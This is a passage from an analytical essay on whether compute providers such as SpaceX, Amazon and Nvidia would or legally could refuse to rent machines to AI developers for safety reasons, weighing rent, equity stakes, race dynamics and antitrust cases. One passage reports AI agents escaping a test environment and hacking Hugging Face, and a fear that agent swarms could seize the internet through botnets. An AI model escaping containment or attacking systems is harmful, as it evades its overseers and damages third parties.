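Anthropic depends on SpaceX too, for somewhere between a sixth and a third of its compute. It warned investors that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access. Yet SpaceX is the large supplier that Anthropic can most easily drop. Musk told Sorkin that Anthropic has to allow for a worst case in which severe limits on AI leave it with more compute than it can use. If that happened, Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments, but it could end the SpaceX leases and save $3.1 billion a month. Both companies can threaten to leave, but for now SpaceX would probably have more trouble replacing a third of its revenue than Anthropic would have replacing the capacity it uses at Colossus 1. That could change if Anthropic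 takes the further 10 gigawatts that Musk says it wants.

### One man's judgement

Musk has never said publicly what would count as "really terrible for the world". He has named no test, no outside evaluator and no procedure by which Anthropic could answer an accusation or fix a problem. His words "if I feel" are fairly accurate, because his control of SpaceX leaves the decision largely to him. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4 per cent of the votes after its share sale, enough to choose and remove a majority of the board. Other shareholders could not outvote him if he ended the leases for a bad reason or continued them despite a good reason to stop.

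His record gives only a rough idea of what he would object to. The February attack concerned bias in Claude's answers, which has little to do with whether a training run is dangerous. By May he was impressed with Anthropic, and in November he called its staff "good people". He may well have learned something in between, but Anthropic could not tell from these statements what to change in its next training run to keep the lease. If a developer doesn't know what would trigger a threat, the threat gives it little reason to change its training, beyond avoiding a public scandal.

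The threat also seems to apply to harm that people can already see. "Doing something really terrible" describes a company whose conduct has become known, probably through a released model, and by then the training run that produced the model would be over.

Musk had one chance to carry out the threat in June, when Amazon's report of a flaw in Fable 5 led the US government to restrict that model and Mythos 5. SpaceX kept supplying Anthropic and signed further agreements with it between then and October. In July Musk wrote that no company had released a model as good as "Mythos/Fable". The episode shows that an official finding of danger was not enough to make him carry out the threat. It doesn't prove that the threat is empty, because he may have agreed with Anthropic that the flaw was minor.

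If Musk ended the leases, his motive would be open to dispute. SpaceX trains Grok-5 at Colossus 2, where Anthropic also rents machines, and it told investors that it might want the capacity back for its own projects. SpaceX could give the same 90 days' notice because it feared Anthropic's next model, because it needed the chips for Grok, or because another customer had offered a higher rent. The filings best support the second reason, the only one of the three that SpaceX gives when describing the deal.

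Musk's approach has more merit than this suggests. He met Anthropic's people before he rented them anything, and he already knew several of them from his time at OpenAI, which he co-founded. If Amodei is right that the danger of a training run depends on how carefully the developer behaves, then the character of the people in charge is relevant evidence, which a provider can't get from power readings or network records. Musk was also willing to change his mind about a company he had attacked in public. But he formed his opinion by talking to people who wanted to rent his data centre, and he couldn't learn anything from meeting them in the spring about a model they would start training in the autumn.

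The short contracts are a stronger point in his favour. Musk says SpaceX asked for them, and they let it leave in 2027 without proving that Anthropic did anything wrong. Neither party to Broadcom's leases has that freedom. SpaceX gave up some security to get it, because Anthropic can leave just as easily. SpaceX has the same right to leave even if it wanted short contracts mainly to use the chips itself.

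From early 2027, SpaceX could also use that right to ask for more precise terms, offering to continue the leases if Anthropic agreed to have an outside evaluator test its models during training and to pause if the results were bad. The extra 10 gigawatts would be a better opportunity. According to IBTimes UK, the companies have announced no contract for that capacity, and Musk gave no delivery schedule, so there is still time to define "really terrible" in writing before Anthropic comes to rely on the capacity.

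## Would restraining a rival pay?

A provider that stops a rival's training run for safety loses the rent, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people. Given the rent Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX, safety alone would rarely give SpaceX a financial reason to refuse a run. A provider with its own models may also win customers from the rival it stops, whether or not the run was dangerous.

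### The provider's calculation

Four quantities matter most, the first three measured in dollars over the same period:

- R is the revenue the provider gives up.
- B is the value to the provider of the harm it avoids if the run stops.
- G is the gain to the provider's own AI business if the run stops.
- s is the replacement share, as a fraction between 0 and 1.

Restraint pays if:

(1 − s)(B + G) > R

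The provider loses all of the rent, but its benefits shrink as the developer finds other machines. If the developer replaces all of them, the share replaced, s, is 1, and the provider has given up the rent without any benefit.

For example, Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to BusinessToday's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, so R is $37.2 billion a year. If Anthropic could replace 80 per cent of the capacity, SpaceX would keep only a fifth of the benefit, and B + G would have to exceed $37.2 billion/0.2, or $186 billion.

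Nobody has measured s, and the formula leaves a lot out. Other customers might avoid a provider that had cut one of them off, and a court might hold a provider liable for what a developer built with its machines. The formula also assumes that a run that loses a fifth of its compute does a fifth less harm, but the developer might finish later and do the same harm. Amodei thinks the value of a delay depends on what developers do with it. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but thinks an extra year or two spent on safety now could greatly reduce the risk.

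R is revenue, not profit. SpaceX would save some electricity by leaving the machines idle, but it would still have paid for the chips and buildings. Vipra and Myers West argue in *Computational Power and AI* (2023) that these high up-front costs give cloud companies a strong incentive to keep large-scale AI going.

The most important omission is the next tenant's rent, which would offset some of the loss. All the figures below are invented except the $37.2 billion.

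| Market for compute | Rent recovered from a new tenant | R | s | B + G must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 80% | $7.4 billion | 0.3 | $10.6 billion |
| The example above | None | $37.2 billion | 0.8 | $186 billion |
| Plentiful | None | $37.2 billion | 0.95 | $744 billion |

A compute shortage strengthens the provider's position because it can easily replace a customer, while the developer would have trouble finding another provider. With compute rents rising in late 2026, the true threshold for SpaceX is probably well below $186 billion.

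A threat is also cheaper than a refusal, since the provider keeps its rent if the customer gives in. If SpaceX thought there was a 10 per cent chance of having to carry out the threat, the expected cost would be $3.7 billion. But Anthropic can make the same calculation, and it has less reason to give in if it concludes that SpaceX would lose far more than it could gain by cutting Anthropic off.

### Who benefits when a run stops

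In a September 2026 essay, Amodei responded to an incident in which AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Suppose a training run were certain to lead to $500 billion of damage, and the provider would bear 2 per cent of it. B is then $10 billion. If the developer replaces 80 per cent of its compute, refusing saves the provider $2 billion and costs it up to $37.2 billion. It saves the world as a whole $100 billion. Even when the harm is certain, refusing could therefore be well worth it for the world and still lose the provider a lot of money.

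In the real incident, the victim was Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI trained its agents. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, so part of the loss from a similar attack would fall on a chip supplier. But most potential victims have no connection with any provider.

### The commercial reason to refuse

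If a run poses no danger, B is zero, but refusing still pays whenever (1 − s)G exceeds R. How likely that is depends on how much of the rival's business the provider could win.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the two companies' combined 28 per cent stake was worth over $300 billion at the $83 price at which Anthropic sold its shares in November. That puts the whole company at a little over $1 trillion. To gain $186 billion by stopping Anthropic, SpaceX would have to capture about a sixth of that value. This seems unlikely, because most of the customers Anthropic lost would probably go to OpenAI or Google rather than to Grok. When compute is scarce, though, SpaceX would need to capture only about 1 per cent. A provider therefore has the strongest commercial motive to refuse a rival when compute is scarce, which is also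 when refusal is most effective for safety.

Jing, who worked on a Federal Trade Commission study of AI partnerships, warns in ProMarket that SpaceX could hurt Anthropic by degrading its service, limiting its capacity or changing its prices at a critical moment. She also worries that SpaceX will earn so much from Anthropic that it stops competing hard. The second outcome seems more likely on current figures. She knows of no public evidence that Nvidia has favoured the developers it partly owns.

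Regulators have taken this motive seriously before. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors also use. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* describes the fear that Nvidia would restrict its rivals' access to those designs to increase its profits. Nvidia and Arm's owner abandoned the deal in February 2022, after authorities in several countries objected.

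Outsiders can't tell how much B and G each contributed to a refusal, but a provider could make a safety motive more believable by giving up G. SpaceX could pause its own large training runs while it kept Anthropic off the machines, or rent the machines to a company that doesn't train frontier models. If it used them to train Grok instead, few people would believe it had acted for safety.

### Owning part of the customer

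Some providers own shares in the developers they supply, so they lose money when those developers do badly. Let k be the fraction of the customer that the provider owns and V the value the customer loses if the run stops. Restraint then pays if:

(1 − s)(B + G − kV) > R

Amazon owns 14.7 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon and $1.8 billion to Google. If a refusal cut the price by a tenth, from $83 to $74.70, Amazon would lose about $16 billion and Google $15 billion. Amazon also holds notes convertible into more shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8 per cent and its loss to about $29 billion.

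Amazon and Google hold non-voting stakes in Anthropic. They profit from its growth but can't use their shares to influence how it trains its models, so their main leverage is still the compute they supply.

Both companies also earn fees on the Claude sales they handle, and Reuters calculated that these fees were about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. If the clouds' share of sales and their fees stayed the same, the two companies would now be collecting about $1.3 billion a quarter, and a refusal would put some of that at risk.

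In July 2026 Amazon also completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, for a stake of roughly 5 per cent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Siegler's *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026) describes such investments as hedges on the big technology companies' own AI work. If Amazon's refusal moved $100 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI, Amazon would lose $14.7 billion on its Anthropic stake and gain about $5 billion on its OpenAI stake.

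After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of the company. Its share has been shrinking since, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, but its income from OpenAI has grown. Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter ending in September 2026, or $40 billion a year at that rate. That is slightly more than SpaceX expects from Anthropic, but it was only 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, while Anthropic provides about a third of SpaceX's. Microsoft could survive losing its customer more easily than SpaceX could, although its OpenAI shares would also lose value.

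Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave. It profits when any of them grows, and also when they race each other, because they compete by buying its chips.

These stakes make restraint less likely, but more credible as a sign of danger. Amazon has no commercial reason to stop Anthropic unless it would win more than 14.7 cents of every dollar Anthropic lost. If it restrained Anthropic anyway, outsiders could reasonably suspect that it had seen something alarming. In June 2026, Amazon warned US officials about the flaw in Fable 5, which shows that a shareholder will sometimes act against its own investment. However, Amazon didn't have to give up any rent to issue that warning.

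### Races in which one competitor supplies another

A provider that trains frontier models also has to consider how a refusal changes the race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's care, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

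A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, its payoff is 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards other teams. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's care depends on its lead. Call the lead L and the leader's care c. The follower can overtake only by taking less care than c − L, so winning is worth at most c − L to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)c to it. The follower stays behind as long as (1 − e)c is at least c − L, which is the same as c being at most L/e. The leader can raise its care to L/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to cut corners and overtake.

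Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the follower's enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a level of care of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader is also the follower's compute provider, it can extend its lead by withdrawing machines from the follower. With a lead of 0.4, it can raise its level of care to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

The result reverses when the provider is the follower. Taking compute from the leader might reduce its lead from 0.4 to 0.2 and raise the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 per cent. SpaceX, whose AI division trails Anthropic, is closer to this position. Refusing to supply compute could hurt Anthropic without stopping it, which could narrow its lead and give both companies reason to take less care. SpaceX could avoid this only by taking away enough compute to become the clear leader, which it can't do because it supplies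 at most a third of Anthropic's compute.

Rent and shares also affect enmity. A follower that earns $37 billion a year from the leader has less to fear from the leader's success. If its enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a lead of only 0.2 is enough for care of 0.8. On this view, SpaceX's lease makes the race safer, and cancelling it would remove that benefit.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut corners on safety. A provider that monitors a rival's training may learn how close the race is. They also found that extra teams can increase the danger, which favours a refusal of compute strong enough to remove a competitor altogether. Their model describes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release many AI systems and learn from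 each other's mistakes. The model is most useful as a warning that slowing one competitor can make another less careful.

In Carlsmith's more hopeful two-country example, each side may prefer to wait if the other does. He compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Both do best by hunting the stag, and neither has reason to leave as long as the other stays.

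You may prefer to wait even if you place little value on a future your competitor leads. Suppose a future your country leads is worth 1 to you, one your competitor leads is worth *v*, and extinction is worth 0. Rushing alone, at Carlsmith's 50 per cent risk of extinction, has an expected value of 0.5. If neither of you rushes, the risk falls to 10 per cent. If the resulting future is then halfway between the two in value, the expected value is 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Waiting is therefore better if *v* is more than about 0.11, provided you trust your competitor to wait too.

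A compute provider can supply only half of that trust. SpaceX has some protection because it could stop renting to Anthropic if Anthropic rushed, but Anthropic has no similar hold over Grok's training. Anthropic would need evidence that SpaceX was also slowing down, for instance from an evaluator working inside both companies. OpenAI and Google would have to join the arrangement too, because neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has much reason to wait while those two companies race.

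Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a player who announces that its opponents will surely race gives them a reason to. Suddenly cancelling a customer's compute could have that effect, especially if the provider then used the machines for its own models. The provider could instead offer to keep supplying compute while both companies accept the same tests. This would cost the provider less, because it would keep its rent, and the customer would find the offer easier to trust.

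Carlsmith also describes a case in which each player slows down regardless of what it expects the other to do. This could happen if a second developer's rush added to the danger from the first's and brought too little benefit to justify it. The provider would then only need to persuade its customer that the danger was real, without threatening anyone.

### When a refusal could be worth the money

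A provider has most reason to refuse if it fears a catastrophe that would destroy its own business too. Musk has put the chance that AI kills all humans at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*. Even so, the threshold for refusing is high for a company that counts only its shareholders' money. Suppose a company worth $2.79 trillion, Amazon's market value in mid-November 2026, faced SpaceX's figures. For B alone to exceed $186 billion, the customer's run would have to add nearly 7 percentage points to the chance of the company losing everything. Musk's estimate covers the whole development of AI, and one developer's next run can account for only part of that risk.

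An owner who cares about human lives for their own sake would set B much higher. Musk has enough votes at SpaceX to act on such a view at the other shareholders' expense. The heads of Amazon and Microsoft would find that harder.

Liability could be a more dependable motive because it doesn't shrink if the developer finds other machines. Suppose a court would make the provider pay a fifth of $500 billion in damage. By refusing to supply the run, the provider avoids its $100 billion share even if the developer trains the same model elsewhere and does the same harm. Refusing would then pay if the chance of the damage were above about 37 per cent, even with no benefit from B or G. But such liability gives the provider no reason to stop the run from happening elsewhere. The provider might also supply the run, keep the rent and ask the developer to cover any damages.

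A provider might also give up revenue to prevent stricter regulation. This motive looked weak in September 2026, when President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. It may have become somewhat stronger since, because by November the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that, as Amodei describes it, favours steps like his plan for evaluators inside AI companies. Still, every provider would benefit from lighter regulation, so each would prefer that another provider gave up the revenue.

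### The endorsements of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his call to slow down, and Musk reposted it within about an hour, writing "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to give independent evaluators the access an employee would have (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support. Three of the four who backed him run or help to run companies that rent out compute, but in the posts The Indian Express collected, none of them offered to make safety a condition of supply.

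The ceiling on Anthropic's SpaceX leases rose from $84.5 billion in the September draft of its prospectus to $120.5 billion in October. Augment reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of contractual commitments and expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount. Its long-term commitments had been about $417 billion early in the year, though it made some of the new ones before Amodei's essay.

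This doesn't prove that the endorsements were insincere. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and developers also need compute to serve customers and do safety research. OpenAI did make a real sacrifice. It had paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned run was reportedly still on hold when Altman wrote his post. But OpenAI chose these delays itself, without a provider forcing it to.

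The evidence about SpaceX is more telling, because a provider can ask for safety conditions on additional capacity without giving up any rent it already earns. SpaceX enlarged the leases that autumn, soon after Musk had publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast, but neither company has published any safety condition attached to the new capacity. Musk may not have wanted one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. If he believes that, he has little reason to withhold compute for training.

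Anthropic might also have resisted. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also expects to lose to its competitors if it can't use AI to build better AI. A condition from SpaceX that left OpenAI and Google free to continue would have put Anthropic at that disadvantage.

Critics doubted the motives of those who had called for a slowdown. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading companies "a cartel by any other name". David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, told them to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hadn't commented on the essay, but a few days earlier he had accused AI developers of stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. Nvidia could affect more developers than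 any other provider, but Huang would put a low value on B if he believes what he said.

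## Would competition and contract law allow it?

In the United States, a company acting alone can usually refuse to supply a competitor, even without a safety reason. The main exception applies to monopolists, and no cloud provider is clearly one. SpaceX's leases probably restrict it more than competition law does. The legal risk is greater for a provider that is dominant in Europe or that agrees with other providers to refuse the same customer.

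### When a company has to supply a rival

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal to monopolise a market or attempt to. Jing applies it to Nvidia but mistakenly calls it section 2 of the Clayton Act. Courts start from the principle that a company may choose its customers. In *Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a seller with no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly may also announce in advance when it will refuse to sell (quoted in Herbert Hovenkamp, *The Antitrust Law of Refusal to Deal*, The Monopoly Problem, 2026). Under that rule, a provider with no such purpose could publish safety conditions and turn away developers that didn't meet them.

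*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the leading case in which a company lost for refusing to deal with a rival. Ski Co. owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. In most seasons from 1962 they sold a joint ticket and divided the revenue according to use. Highlands' share averaged 16.5 per cent over four seasons in the mid-1970s. In 1978 Ski Co. offered to continue only if Highlands accepted a fixed 12.5 per cent. Highlands refused, and Ski Co. then wouldn't sell it lift tickets even at retail price. Highlands' share of Aspen skiing fell from 20.5 to 11 per cent in four years.

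The trial judge told the jury that a refusal is lawful if the company has valid business reasons for it. The jury found for Highlands and set its losses at $2.5 million, which the court tripled, as the Sherman Act requires. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

The Court narrowed this exception in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004). An AT&T customer claimed that Verizon, which ran New York's local phone network, had handled rival phone companies' orders badly to keep customers from switching to them. The Court ruled for Verizon and placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Ski Co. had ended a voluntary arrangement, which suggested it was giving up profit to hurt a rival. Verizon had shared its network only because a 1996 law required it to. It also didn't sell the parts it shared to the public, whereas Ski Co. sold lift tickets to everyone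 except its rival.

Lower courts have narrowed the exception further. In *Qualcomm* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states where most of these companies are based, set three conditions for liability. One is that the refusal's only conceivable purpose is to give up short-term benefits for higher profits later from excluding competitors, according to Truth on the Market's *Clarifying Antitrust Law by Straightening Teeth* (2024). Such claims remain possible, though. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026) cites a 2020 decision in which another appeals court rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended them.

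A developer that never had a contract with the provider would have to rely on the essential facilities doctrine, which requires a monopolist to share something that competitors need and can't reasonably build for themselves, if sharing is practical. Lower courts developed the doctrine, and in *Trinko* the Supreme Court declined to say whether it was valid. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit seemed to treat it as an exception separate from the one in *Aspen*, according to Network Law Review. But the app maker that brought the case lost, even though Apple had stopped sharing heart-rate data it used to provide.

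Compute would be hard to describe as an essential facility. Anthropic rents from at least four cloud companies and uses three families of chips. Nvidia's chips come closest, but Google trains Gemini largely without them.

### Ending a contract and never signing one

Amazon has already faced a claim like this over its cloud from Subspace, a company that sped up internet traffic for online games. Subspace said Amazon had stopped cloud customers from connecting through Subspace's network and had driven it out of business. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington State dismissed the competition claims but allowed Subspace to amend them (A&O Shearman, *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company*, 2026). The judge accepted that ending the connections could be a refusal to deal under *Aspen*. But the judge found Amazon's 40 per cent share of cloud computing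 too small to show a dangerous probability of monopoly, because Subspace hadn't shown that Amazon's rivals would be unable to expand.

SpaceX has perhaps 4 per cent of the world's AI compute, so it is much further from monopoly. Even if it meets Musk's target for the end of 2027, its share will be at most 20 per cent.

| Refusal | Has the provider supplied this customer? | Does it have monopoly power? | Risk under section 2 |
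|---|---|---|---|
| Meta declines to rent machines to Anthropic | No | No, it has no cloud business | Very low |
| SpaceX ends Anthropic's leases | Yes, for billions of dollars | No | Low |
| Amazon ends Anthropic's contract | Yes, as its largest supplier in 2025 | Doubtful | Low to moderate |
| Nvidia stops selling chips for OpenAI's use | Yes, mostly through cloud companies | Probably | Highest of the four |

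Nvidia's risk depends on whom the refusal helps. OpenAI mainly buys chips, so it isn't a direct competitor as Highlands was. But if Nvidia refused to supply a developer on safety grounds while supplying another in which it held shares, the refused developer would have a better case.

A developer could also try to define the market more narrowly. Anthropic has adapted its software to Amazon's Trainium chips, so it might argue that Amazon is the only seller in the relevant market. Subspace made a similar argument. The judge agreed that switching clouds was costly, but Subspace also had to show that the restrictions weren't generally known when customers chose Amazon's cloud, and it hadn't. Anthropic would have the same trouble with SpaceX, because the leases it signed include a term letting either side leave on 90 days' notice.

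### Dominant companies in Europe

EU law forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, which the OECD describes as the ability to act largely independently of competitors, customers and suppliers. European courts presume dominance at a market share of 50 per cent and have occasionally found it at about 40 per cent. The OECD thinks several layers of the AI supply chain probably contain dominant firms, though it knew of no completed enforcement case about AI infrastructure.

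*Bronner* (1998) is the main European case on whether a company must start supplying a rival. The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted a much larger competitor to deliver its papers to readers' homes for a fee. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher, it had no objective justification, and the service was indispensable. Home delivery wasn't indispensable, because the publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks. A developer that can rent compute from another cloud provider would probably lose for the same reason.

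The Android Auto judgment of February 2025 made some refusals of access easier to challenge. Google had kept an app for finding electric-car chargers off Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen, and Italy's competition authority had fined it about €102 million. The Court of Justice held that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company built the platform for others to use. It can be enough that access makes the rival's product more attractive.

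A developer would argue that the newer rule applies to Amazon because it built its cloud for others to use. SpaceX could reply that xAI built Colossus for itself, which is closer to *Bronner*. Renting out chips also differs in practice from allowing apps on Android Auto, because a cloud provider can't rent the same chips to two customers at once, whereas adding an app doesn't displace the existing ones.

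European law is stricter than American law about existing customers. Since the 1970s the Court of Justice has held that a dominant supplier can't cut off a regular customer without a good reason. If Nvidia were dominant and stopped supplying a European developer such as Mistral, it would have to justify the decision. In an American court, Mistral would first have to fit its claim within the narrow *Aspen* exception.

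### Is safety a defence?

In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether that was true. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

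That case concerned an agreement among competitors. When a single company refuses to deal, the court asks whether it was trying to exclude a rival, and a safety concern can be evidence that it wasn't. If Amazon had an evaluator's report that a particular Anthropic training run was dangerous, its reason for refusing would be based on one customer's conduct, like a landlord's reason for evicting a tenant who stores explosives. If Amazon argued instead that developers were competing too fast and somebody had to slow them down, its argument would be much closer to the engineers'.

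It is less clear whether a monopolist could justify a restriction by citing harm to the public, because courts usually look for a benefit to the company or its customers. A provider would have a stronger case if it could point to its own liability, its reputation or the security of its data centres.

A provider that competes with its customer would often have mixed motives. Courts are now considering that problem in a case about Align Technology, which makes Invisalign teeth aligners. Align ended an agreement that had made its products work with scanners from a competitor, 3Shape, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Ninth Circuit to Overturn Summary Judgment*. In February 2024 a judge ruled for Align without a trial. He found evidence that Align wanted to harm 3Shape but also evidence of a valid business reason, which he thought was enough, according to Shearman & Sterling's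 *Northern District Of California Grants Summary Judgment*.

The U.S. Department of Justice disagreed with such a lenient test. It argued in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2024) that a monopolist's reason must be both valid and sufficient to justify the refusal. According to Varona's *9th Circ. Revives Antitrust Suits Against Invisalign* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling on 5 October 2026 because Align's true reason was still in dispute.

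After this decision, a monopolist that stopped a rival's training run might have to defend its motives at trial. If SpaceX ever became a monopolist, Anthropic's lawyers could show the jury Musk's February post attacking Anthropic and his August jibe that SpaceX couldn't compete. A provider would have a much better defence if it had an outside evaluator's findings dated before the refusal.

European courts have been less willing to let dominant companies police safety. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, defended its attempts to keep other companies' nails out of its guns by arguing that those nails were dangerous. In 1991 an EU court said Hilti should have taken its concerns to the safety authorities instead of acting on its own. But in the Android Auto judgment, the Court of Justice accepted that a company may refuse access that would compromise the security of its own platform. That would help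 a provider whose customer's AI agents were attacking its servers more than it would help a provider that feared what the finished model might do to other people.

### Why acting together is riskier

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies when a company agrees with its competitors to refuse a customer. The customer has to prove that the agreement existed and unreasonably restrained trade, but not that anyone was a monopolist. Courts treat some boycotts by competitors as illegal without examining their effects. The Ninth Circuit revived one such claim, brought by a new swimming league against a rule that stopped national federations from affiliating with it, according to A&O Shearman's *Plaintiffs Alleging Per Se Group Boycott Win Reversal In Ninth Circuit*.

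Suppose Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed not to rent to any developer that failed a certain safety test. Each could probably adopt that rule alone at little risk, but together they own more than half of the world's AI compute, and all three sell models that compete with their customers'. A developer they refused could rely directly on *Professional Engineers*.

Section 1 also carries criminal penalties, though prosecutors use them mainly against secret price-fixing. The OECD describes a memory-chip cartel for which Samsung paid $300 million in 2005 and some of its executives went to prison. A published safety agreement would be very different, but a company's lawyers would still be cautious about it.

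Courts are more lenient toward an agreement between a provider and its own customer than toward one between rival providers. In August 2026, another appeals court held in *Quadvest* that a supply contract between companies that may be rivals elsewhere can still count as an agreement between supplier and customer, so it isn't automatically illegal (summarised in A&O Shearman, 2026). If SpaceX made testing a condition of Anthropic's lease, a court would therefore probably consider the condition's actual effects on competition. SpaceX would take a bigger legal risk if it first agreed on the same condition with Amazon.

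### Parler's suit against Amazon

Parler, a social network with about 15 million accounts, ran on Amazon's cloud. After a mob attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon told Parler that posts encouraging violence broke its rules. Amazon gave notice on 9 January and shut off the service the following night. Parler sued the next morning and asked the court to order Amazon to restore the service.

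Parler alleged that Amazon had conspired to help Twitter, a competing network, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. It also claimed that Amazon had broken its contract with Parler and wrongfully interfered with Parler's business. Parler didn't bring a claim under section 2, so the case didn't test whether a cloud provider has a duty to deal.

On 21 January 2021, Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington denied Parler a preliminary injunction against Amazon (*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). She found no evidence that Amazon and Twitter had acted together. Parler had complained that Amazon took no action against Twitter over similar posts, but Amazon didn't yet host Twitter's main service.

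For its contract claim, Parler relied on a clause that gave a customer 30 days to correct a serious breach before Amazon could terminate. The next clause let Amazon terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and it could suspend any customer that broke the agreement. Parler didn't deny that some posts had broken the rules, so the judge thought the claim would probably fail.

Parler said the shutdown threatened it with extinction, but admitted that money could make up for much of the harm. The judge added that forcing Amazon to host violent posts would be against the public interest. She didn't dismiss Parler's claims, because at this stage she only had to decide whether Parler was likely to win.

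The Parler case is encouraging for a provider that wants to act quickly. Amazon's rules prohibited activities that "may be harmful to others, our operations or reputation", and a provider could argue that such wording covers a dangerous training run even before anyone is hurt. But Anthropic, unlike Parler, would dispute the breach. A judge would also have to assess a prediction about an unfinished model instead of posts that anyone could read. And a customer that spends billions of dollars can negotiate narrower terms than Parler had.

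### What cloud investors already know

The Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives some idea of what the largest developers have agreed to. The agency's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using confidential documents from 2024 and earlier. The staff concealed many details, so the report often doesn't show which company had which right.

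At least one cloud company could consult its developer's leaders, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. In at least one partnership, the developer couldn't release a new model on its own before offering it on its partner's cloud. The published version mentions no right to stop a training run for safety.

The cloud companies also received far more than the billing and network records an ordinary provider holds. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code. Some engineers worked inside the partner company, and one respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company received weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

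A provider with this access could judge a run's safety much better than one that sees only power and network readings, but it would have more trouble proving an innocent motive. If Amazon stopped a run after studying Anthropic's methods and sales, Anthropic could argue that Amazon had acted on that commercial information.

The staff worried that these partnerships might lead a cloud company to limit compute for developers it hadn't invested in. They also found that the partnerships can make it harder for developers to leave. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and it was apparently still moving 17 months later. The staff didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) said it was uncertain how significant the study would be under the Trump administration.

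### Notice, harm clauses and damages

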